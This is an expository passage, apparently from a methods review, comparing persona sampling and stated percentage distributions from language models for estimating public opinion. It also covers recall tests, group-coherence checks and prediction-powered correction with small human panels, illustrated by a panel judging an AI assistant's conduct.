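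Direct elicitation can still reasonably be defended after this test. The margin is half a point over six comparisons, life events aren't opinions, and copying the national table requires a real national survey, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have. The models' answers also roughly reflected which groups reported an event more often. In a follow-up with 30 groups, Doudkin asked personas for percentages and compared how far each group lay above or below the average with the same differences in the human data. The typical correlation was 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other, though he had picked groups that differed widely, which raises such correlations. The percentages themselves were too high or too low.

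Another way to test for recall is to request the material directly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could reproduce items from Lithuanian questionnaires when given either the item's number or the text of the item before it. Twenty-two of the models never came close to the published wording. Across all 37, the correlation between recall and the quality of the simulated answers was −0.04. This is good evidence that the models weren't reciting the questionnaire, but a model that can't reproduce a question's wording can still have learned that about 60% of respondents said yes. Doudkin found that models declined to recite published result tables, but he warns that they could still start from a partly recalled figure and adjust it.

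### Surveys held after the training cutoff

If interviewers ask the question after the model's training cutoff, the result can't be in the training text. In forecasting, restricting a test to outcomes after the cutoff can change how models rank. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models by their accuracy on 208 questions, then on 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' cutoffs. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the second set is smaller and about half of its questions are new.

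For opinion surveys, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) comes closest to testing models on results absent from their training text. Four models estimated country-level percentages from a global survey reported in a February 2024 paper. GPT-4o mini has a reported cutoff of October 2023, so the published figures should not have been in its training text. The other three models have cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, after the survey paper was published.

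The study checks for memorised figures on the assumption that they would be almost exact, and it also alters and removes information in the prompts. But an inexact figure could still come from memory. The stated distribution for the Turkish election was 0.051 from the official result, and recall is still the best explanation for it. Even a model that had never read this survey could have read older ones about the climate.

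Doudkin's study includes GPT-4o-mini and a 2024 survey that should postdate the model's training, so it happens to come close to a test on results the model had not seen in training. Doudkin does not claim that it is such a test, because he noted the model's exact version only after collecting the answers, and results for similar questions from earlier editions of the survey were already public.

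A model can do well on any test of this kind by remembering old results, because public opinion usually changes slowly. For example, a model that remembered the 2022 figures would do well on a 2026 survey that repeated the questions. Özkan tried to get around this by comparing the direction of change in American attitudes between 2016 and 2022 with the direction the models predicted. He used cosine similarity, on which 1 means the same pattern of change, and the three models scored 0.46, 0.69 and 0.70. They tracked changing views of marijuana and homosexuality well but failed on trust in other people. Both years are before the models' cutoffs, however, and he concludes that a survey from after the cutoff is still necessary.

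A convincing test would put new questions, such as the one about the councillor, to real people after the model's training cutoff and to the model without web access. It would run both procedures on every question and compare the results with an equal split across the answer options and with the nearest older survey result. If stated distributions still scored better than personas, recall could not be the reason. No such test seems to exist yet.

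### Estimates for groups that don't add up

Some errors can be found without human data. Suppose a model estimates that 64% of men and 54% of women side with the assistant, but that 70% of all adults do. No mixture of the two groups can produce 70%. If half the adults are men, the group figures imply 59%, and at least one of the three estimates must be wrong by 5.5 points or more.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, turned this into a formal check. Their weak test only requires the overall average to lie between the averages for the groups. The strong test also requires the same mixture of groups to explain every question. These invented estimates pass the weak test and fail the strong one:

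| Information withheld | Men, yes | Women, yes | All adults, yes | Share of men this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 64% | 54% | 59% | 50% |
| Phone number | 70% | 50% | 66% | 80% |

Each row is possible by itself, but one population can't be half men and four-fifths men.

The researchers had models rate how harmful claims were to particular groups, on a six-point scale, in the role of a man, a woman or an average person. They tried six models, four divisive topics and four wordings for the average person, for 96 combinations in all. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test on at least 80% of the claims, and only two did so on 90%. In 19 combinations, a fixed mixture of men and women could account for the averages. GPT-5-mini, the only model tested that reasons before answering, did not do much better.

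These were averages of repeated ratings by personas, so they are evidence about persona sampling. It is an open question whether stated percentages fail as often. The weak test is also strict when the two groups hardly differ. If men average 3.50 and women 3.55, an overall average of 3.60 fails, although an error that small would rarely matter.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found a more serious failure, this time in option probabilities. They asked GPT-4 and three Llama models a question about abortion law from a 2020 American election survey. The personas ranged from no description to a combination of sex, race, education and religion, and the researchers weighted the groups by size before adding them up. With up to three attributes, the leading answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Once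 the descriptions included religion, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About 50% of the survey's participants chose the first answer and 23% the second.

The pooling identity implies that dividing the same population more finely can't change the total if the probabilities are right. The models' probabilities must therefore have been wrong for at least one of the divisions. The models may have treated any mention of religion as a sign of strict views on abortion.

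Direct elicitation can easily avoid contradictions of this kind by requesting percentages only for the groups and calculating the total from them. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) does this with weights from public population statistics. It multiplies the shares for the separate attributes as if they were unrelated, which again produces too many 19-year-olds with doctorates. A language model then removes implausible combinations. The total necessarily agrees with the groups, but it is only as accurate as the group estimates, and dividing the population by age may still give a different total from dividing it by sex.

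A model can also pass both coherence tests by giving every group the same percentages. Neumann and colleagues therefore also check the differences between groups. Men and women should agree about a claim such as "A circle is round" and can be expected to differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models in this check met both expectations. On the abortion claims, real women's harm ratings averaged about 1.8 points above men's. An early version of GPT-3.5 overstated this gap at 3.4 points, and GPT-4 understated it at 0.1.

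A model whose answers are coherent across groups may still combine answers to different questions unrealistically. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real ones over whole questionnaires. In its main tests, every model did worse than a baseline that drew the answer to each question independently. Correcting the share of each answer put the models ahead of that baseline, but they still did worse than a statistical model that also reproduces the correlations between answers.

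## Combining either procedure with a small real panel

A few real people's answers to the same question can reveal errors that no check on the model alone would find. Suppose an organisation runs a panel on how AI assistants should behave, with hundreds of cases like the one about the councillor's address, and can afford to ask roughly 100 randomly chosen adults about each case. How much a model can add depends on whether the organisers want particular people's verdicts, the share on each side, or only the majority verdict.

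### Individual verdicts, shares and majorities

Only personas can supply answers for individuals, and the error that matters is how often a persona disagrees with the person it represents. This error falls slowly as prompts become more detailed. In the Dutch study by Jia and colleagues, adding background variables and past answers to the prompts improved the estimated share of people giving each answer far more than it improved how often personas matched individuals. Matches were rarest for people with unusual patterns of answers.

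In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) had models simulate what Americans ate in a day. The best method missed a person's energy intake by 815 kilocalories on average, while the mean intake was 1,766. Among women in their late sixties with the same recorded traits, real intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and a model given only those traits can't distinguish between them. The organisers therefore shouldn't use a persona to fill in the verdict of a panelist who didn't reply.

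Both procedures can supply shares, and total variation distance measures the relevant error. Stated distributions have usually been closer to the human shares.

For the majority outcome, only errors that cross 50% matter. In the councillor case, where 58% back the assistant, an estimate of 95% gives the right majority despite being 37 points off, but an error of only 10 points, to 48%, gives the wrong one. Collapsed personas can therefore be good enough. But if they all say yes, the organisers will record a 58/42 split as settled, and if they use disagreement to decide which cases need human review, they will miss this one.

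Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that the procedure that better estimates shares can be worse at identifying the majority. Their models predicted how human annotators had labelled texts for hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The researchers compared stated percentages with ten repeated answers in 120 matched settings. Stated percentages were closer to the annotators' split in 92.5% of the settings, and in 98.3% when the texts were divisive. They predicted the majority label better in only 28.3%. The prompt for repeated answers included no personas and asked for the most likely human label, which favoured the majority and discouraged variety.

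### Subtracting the model's average error

With some real answers, the organisers can measure how far the model is off and correct for it. Krsteski and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. With invented results for the councillor case, it works like this:

1. Draw 2,000 profiles at random from the population and have a persona answer for each. Suppose 1,540 say yes, or 77%.
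2. Ask 100 randomly chosen adults. Suppose 62 say yes.
3. Create a persona for each of these 100 people with the same model and prompt, without revealing their verdicts. Suppose 80 of the personas say yes.
4. The model is 18 points too high on the people whose real answers are available. Subtract this from the simulated share: 77% − 18 points = 59%.

As a formula, with y for a real answer, ŷ for a simulated one, and yes counted as 1:

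estimate = average ŷ over the 2,000 + average of (y − ŷ) over the 100.

The correction removes the average error, but it also adds noise, because personas and panelists disagree in both directions:

| | Persona says yes | Persona says no |
|---|---|---|
| Panelist says yes | 54 | 8 |
| Panelist says no | 26 | 12 |

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 4.9 points for the panel alone. The corrected estimate of 59% happens to be closer to the true 58% than the panel's 62%, but on average the organisers would have got a more accurate estimate from the panel alone.

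A tuned version avoids this by multiplying every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1. Its variance is

λ² × Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n,

where N is 2,000 and n is 100. The best λ here is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 61% and a standard error of 4.7 points. This is the precision one would expect from about 105 panelists without a model.

The gain is small because the personas' answers correlate with the real ones at only 0.23. If the correlation were 0.5, the 100 panelists would be as informative as about 131.

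Rearranging the formula shows what the model contributes:

estimate = panel's share + λ × (simulated share in the population − simulated share among the panelists).

In the example, this is 62 + 0.26 × (77 − 80), or about 61. Judging by the personas, the 100 panelists are slightly more favourable to the assistant than the population, so the estimate moves down a little. If every persona says yes, both simulated shares are 100% and the model doesn't change the estimate. A single stated distribution doesn't change it either, because a figure such as 61% for the whole population applies equally to the panelists and to everyone else, and so cancels out.

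Separate percentages for each group can help correct for a panel that contains too many members of one group. Suppose again that 60% of people each back the assistant with probability 0.7 and the other 40% with probability 0.4. If the model correctly states 70% and 40% support for the two groups, and the organisers use these figures as the predictions, the 100 panelists give an estimate as precise as about 109 would alone. If personas draw their answers at random with the correct probabilities, the equivalent number is less than 101. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) allows for such randomness in the predictions, but the randomness adds to the variance.

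Random variety is therefore a disadvantage here, although persona sampling needs it to produce accurate shares. Personas that always gave their group's more likely answer would do as well as the percentages, because the two groups would still give different answers.

### What the guarantee requires

For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. Averaged over many random panels, it equals the true share, because the model's average error in the population and its average error on the panelists cancel. The method also provides confidence intervals, which should contain the true share at about the stated rate. Tuning λ on the same 100 answers makes the guarantee approximate, but this matters less as the panel grows.

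The guarantee holds only if the panelists and the 2,000 profiles are independent random draws from the same population and nobody has trained the model on the panelists' answers. The organisers also can't choose whom to ask next based on the answers so far, unless they use a method designed for that.

The method doesn't correct for a self-selected panel. Suppose people who volunteer to judge AI systems like such systems more than average, and 72% of volunteers would back the assistant. If nothing in their profiles shows this, the estimate will settle near 72% rather than 58%, and its confidence interval will be no wider. Krsteski and colleagues assume simple random sampling and note that real surveys would also need weights for their design and for people who don't respond.

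Combining the simulation with a real panel makes only the total unbiased. The 1,540 simulated yes answers don't change, so anyone who analyses them or asks those personas to explain their verdicts will still be working with the original errors.

### Results with 100 human answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on the diet survey and on two Pew questions. One asked Americans to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. The researchers drew 100 participants at random and treated the others as people whose answers they didn't have. Three small open models and GPT-4o-mini supplied the simulated answers. The errors below are percentages of the true mean, averaged over the three questions:

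| Source of the simulated answers | No correction | Full correction | Tuned λ | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Personas written from past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 1.0–14.2% |
| Model trained on the survey's earlier rounds | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.0–2.8% |
| Model trained on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3–1.9% |

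The last column gives the range over the three questions with a tuned λ. A gain of 14.2% means that 100 human answers were worth about 114. With the full correction, the same 100 answers were worth only 57 to 68 on average, so the loss in the councillor example isn't unusual.

The fall in error from 35–86% to 3–5% comes mostly from the human answers. The average λ was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With weights this low, the estimate is close to the plain average of the 100 human answers, which would be unbiased without any model. The gain in effective sample size better measures what the model adds.

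That gain depends on the model and the question. With personas based on past answers, GPT-4o-mini's gains were 17.8% for diet, 15.7% for living standards and 3.8% for the Supreme Court. All gains shrank as the researchers increased the human sample from 50 to 200.

A further test asked how much money people would need to join a vaccine trial with a 1 in 1,000 risk of an incurable disease, a question closer to a moral judgement. The errors were 60% to 95% before correction and 7% to 10% after it, but combining 100 human answers with the model's was only as informative as having 101 or 102 human answers. Krsteski and colleagues suspect that demographics are weak predictors of such choices. They may also be weak predictors of verdicts on the councillor case.

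Applying one correction to the whole population can also make some groups' results worse. In the diet data, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups the researchers list, including men, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Organisers who plan to publish results by group need enough panelists in each group to check its results separately.

### Dividing scarce human answers

The organisers could use some of the real answers to train the model and the rest to correct it. No answer can serve both purposes, because the model's errors on its training examples are misleadingly small.

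Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers from the diet survey in different proportions. The error was lowest when 20% went to training. These are averages over three ranges:

| Share used for training | Error | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| About 40% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 60% or more | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Their advice depends on the purpose:

- For the most accurate population estimate, train on a minority of the answers and keep most for correction.
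- To reduce the number of people needed, again keep most answers for correction, but use personas based on past answers.
- With very little data or computing power, put demographics in the prompt and use all the answers for correction.
- For a model that will answer follow-up questions, train it on all the answers, since correcting a total doesn't improve individual replies.

For a single question, even using 20% of the answers for training may be too much. If the gain is relative to the 800 answers left for correction, as in the main experiment, 0.3% is equivalent to two or three extra answers, while training used 200. A plain average of all 1,000 answers would then be more precise. Training makes more sense if the organisers can reuse the model for hundreds of cases, but this experiment covered only one question.

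When there are many cases, the organisers also have to decide how many people to ask about each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys that have both real and simulated answers to learn which kinds of question are hard to correct. The organisers can then divide the panelists among the cases before collecting any human answers. By the usual rule for dividing a sample, a case should get twice as many panelists if the model's errors on it have twice the standard deviation. A large but constant error needs no extra panelists, because a few answers are enough to measure it.

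Human data can also go into the persona descriptions, but this improved results slowly in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. Using people's true demographics to place personas in the right groups reduced the error in all 12 combinations of source and target survey, by 0.016 on average, but the personas still beat a prompt with a single attribute in only six. Adding answers from the target survey helped more. Without true demographics, the personas' error was 0.031 higher than the single-attribute prompt's when built from 12 of the survey's 60 questions, and 0.014 higher with 48. With true demographics, the personas had the lower error from 24 questions on, but by only 0.002 until the number reached 48.

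By comparison, putting the new question to 100 random members of a group would give an expected error of at most about 0.06 with three answer options. Organisers who can reach people will usually gain more by asking them the new question than by collecting their history for a persona.

### Correcting stated percentages across cases

A stated distribution contains no individual answers to compare with the panelists'. Instead, the organisers can take questions for which they already have real results and compare each result with the stated distribution.

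Suppose that in earlier cases real support averaged 68% when the model stated 80%, and 56% when it stated 60%. The model exaggerates majorities, and a simple rule fits both figures:

corrected share = 50 + 0.6 × (stated share − 50).

For the councillor case, a stated 61% becomes about 57%, without any new panelists.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this approach on 92 questions from three surveys. They fitted a regression to predict the human share for each answer option from the model's share, applied it to held-out questions, and rescaled the corrected shares to sum to 1. They did the same with five repeated answers to one prompt. The scores below are based on the Wasserstein distance and averaged over five models, with prompts that named a demographic group. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

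| Questions | Stated | Stated, corrected | Repeated answers | Repeated, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and health | 84.0 | 88.3 | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| American opinion | 83.4 | 86.5 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Values and moral opinions | 75.9 | 83.9 | 55.4 | 80.2 |

The correction improved 94.8% of the settings, by an average of 16.3 points, but most of that gain came from repeated answers. Stated distributions gained about 5 points. On American opinion, repeated answers overtook stated distributions once both were corrected.

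Part of this improvement may have little to do with the models. On the values questions, when the prompt named no group, nine of 15 combinations of model and method had the same corrected score of 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. Most likely, the regression gave no weight to the model's output and predicted similar shares for every option. That can raise the score, but the prediction then contains almost no information about the new question. Organisers can check for this by scoring a prediction of equal shares on the same held-back questions.

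Between one and ten human distributions, each for one group on one question, were often enough for the method to come close to the lowest error. But it lacks the kind of guarantee that prediction-powered inference has, because the model may err differently on the next question than it did on earlier ones. It also made the estimates for some groups worse. With stated distributions from prompts that named no group, the average score for Western Africa rose from 80.6 to 89.4, but the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. A straight-line rule such as the one above also can't correct a wrong majority, because it never changes which option leads.

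If the organisers have also asked 100 people about the new case, they can average the panel's estimate with the model's. Suppose corrected percentages missed the real results by about 10 points in earlier cases. A stated share with that error is worth about 24 ideal draws, so the panel's 62% gets a weight of 100 and the model's 57% a weight of 24, which gives an average of 61%. This adds more information than the personas in the earlier example, which were worth 5 panelists, but it gives up the guarantee. If the model is 30 points off in this case, it will pull the estimate about 6 points away from the truth.

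### Evidence on judgements of AI behaviour

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared persona sampling with stated distributions on a representative panel's judgements of how an AI assistant should behave. Ni and colleagues come closest, with data that include annotators' preferences between chatbot replies. Those annotators weren't a sample of the public, and they judged helpfulness rather than whether the chatbot had behaved as it should.

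Even there, stated percentages did poorly when people disagreed. On the divisive pairs of replies, the average error was 0.20 to 0.29, depending on the type of model and prompt. The minority share was always between a third and a half, so always answering 50/50 would have given an error of at most 0.17. The models were also poor at identifying the divisive pairs, with a correlation of at most 0.23 between predicted and real disagreement across all pairs.

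Models that reason at length may be a bad choice for this task. Across five sets of divisive texts, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of the settings, although brief reasoning did help the chat models. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.

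On moral questions in the values survey in the table above, stated distributions did better than repeated answers by about 20 points before correction. The repeated answers came from prompts with a single demographic attribute, and there were only five, so the estimate from them is coarse.

Other moral studies have tested only sampling. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares people's verdicts on moral dilemmas with repeated answers from plain prompts, demographic personas and panels of several models. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), human ratings of who was to blame in a dilemma centred on the neutral value of 3. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas averaged below 3, meaning they blamed the person telling the story. A broader mix of personas can't remove an error that all of them share. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive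 attributions in large language models* (2026) tested five models on judgements of whistleblowing. Changing a persona's age, gender or student status made little difference, and several models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

The survey evidence suggests that stated distributions will also be closer than single persona answers to real opinion on AI behaviour, but it doesn't support much confidence in the figures. On the few two-option questions that Jang and colleagues tested, stated shares from small models were off by about 14 points. Opinion on AI behaviour could be even harder to estimate, because models have been trained on fewer polls about it. Developers also train assistants on when to decline a request, and a model's estimates may reflect those rules instead of public opinion, though nobody seems to have measured that effect.

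An organisation with a real panel could run the missing comparison at little extra cost. For each of its first twenty or thirty cases, it could ask 100 people and run both procedures before anyone sees the panel's answers. It could then score both procedures, and an even split, against those answers. The panel's sampling error would average about 4 points per case, so the comparison could detect a model that is typically 14 points off. The organisation could also use the results to correct the model's percentages for later cases.
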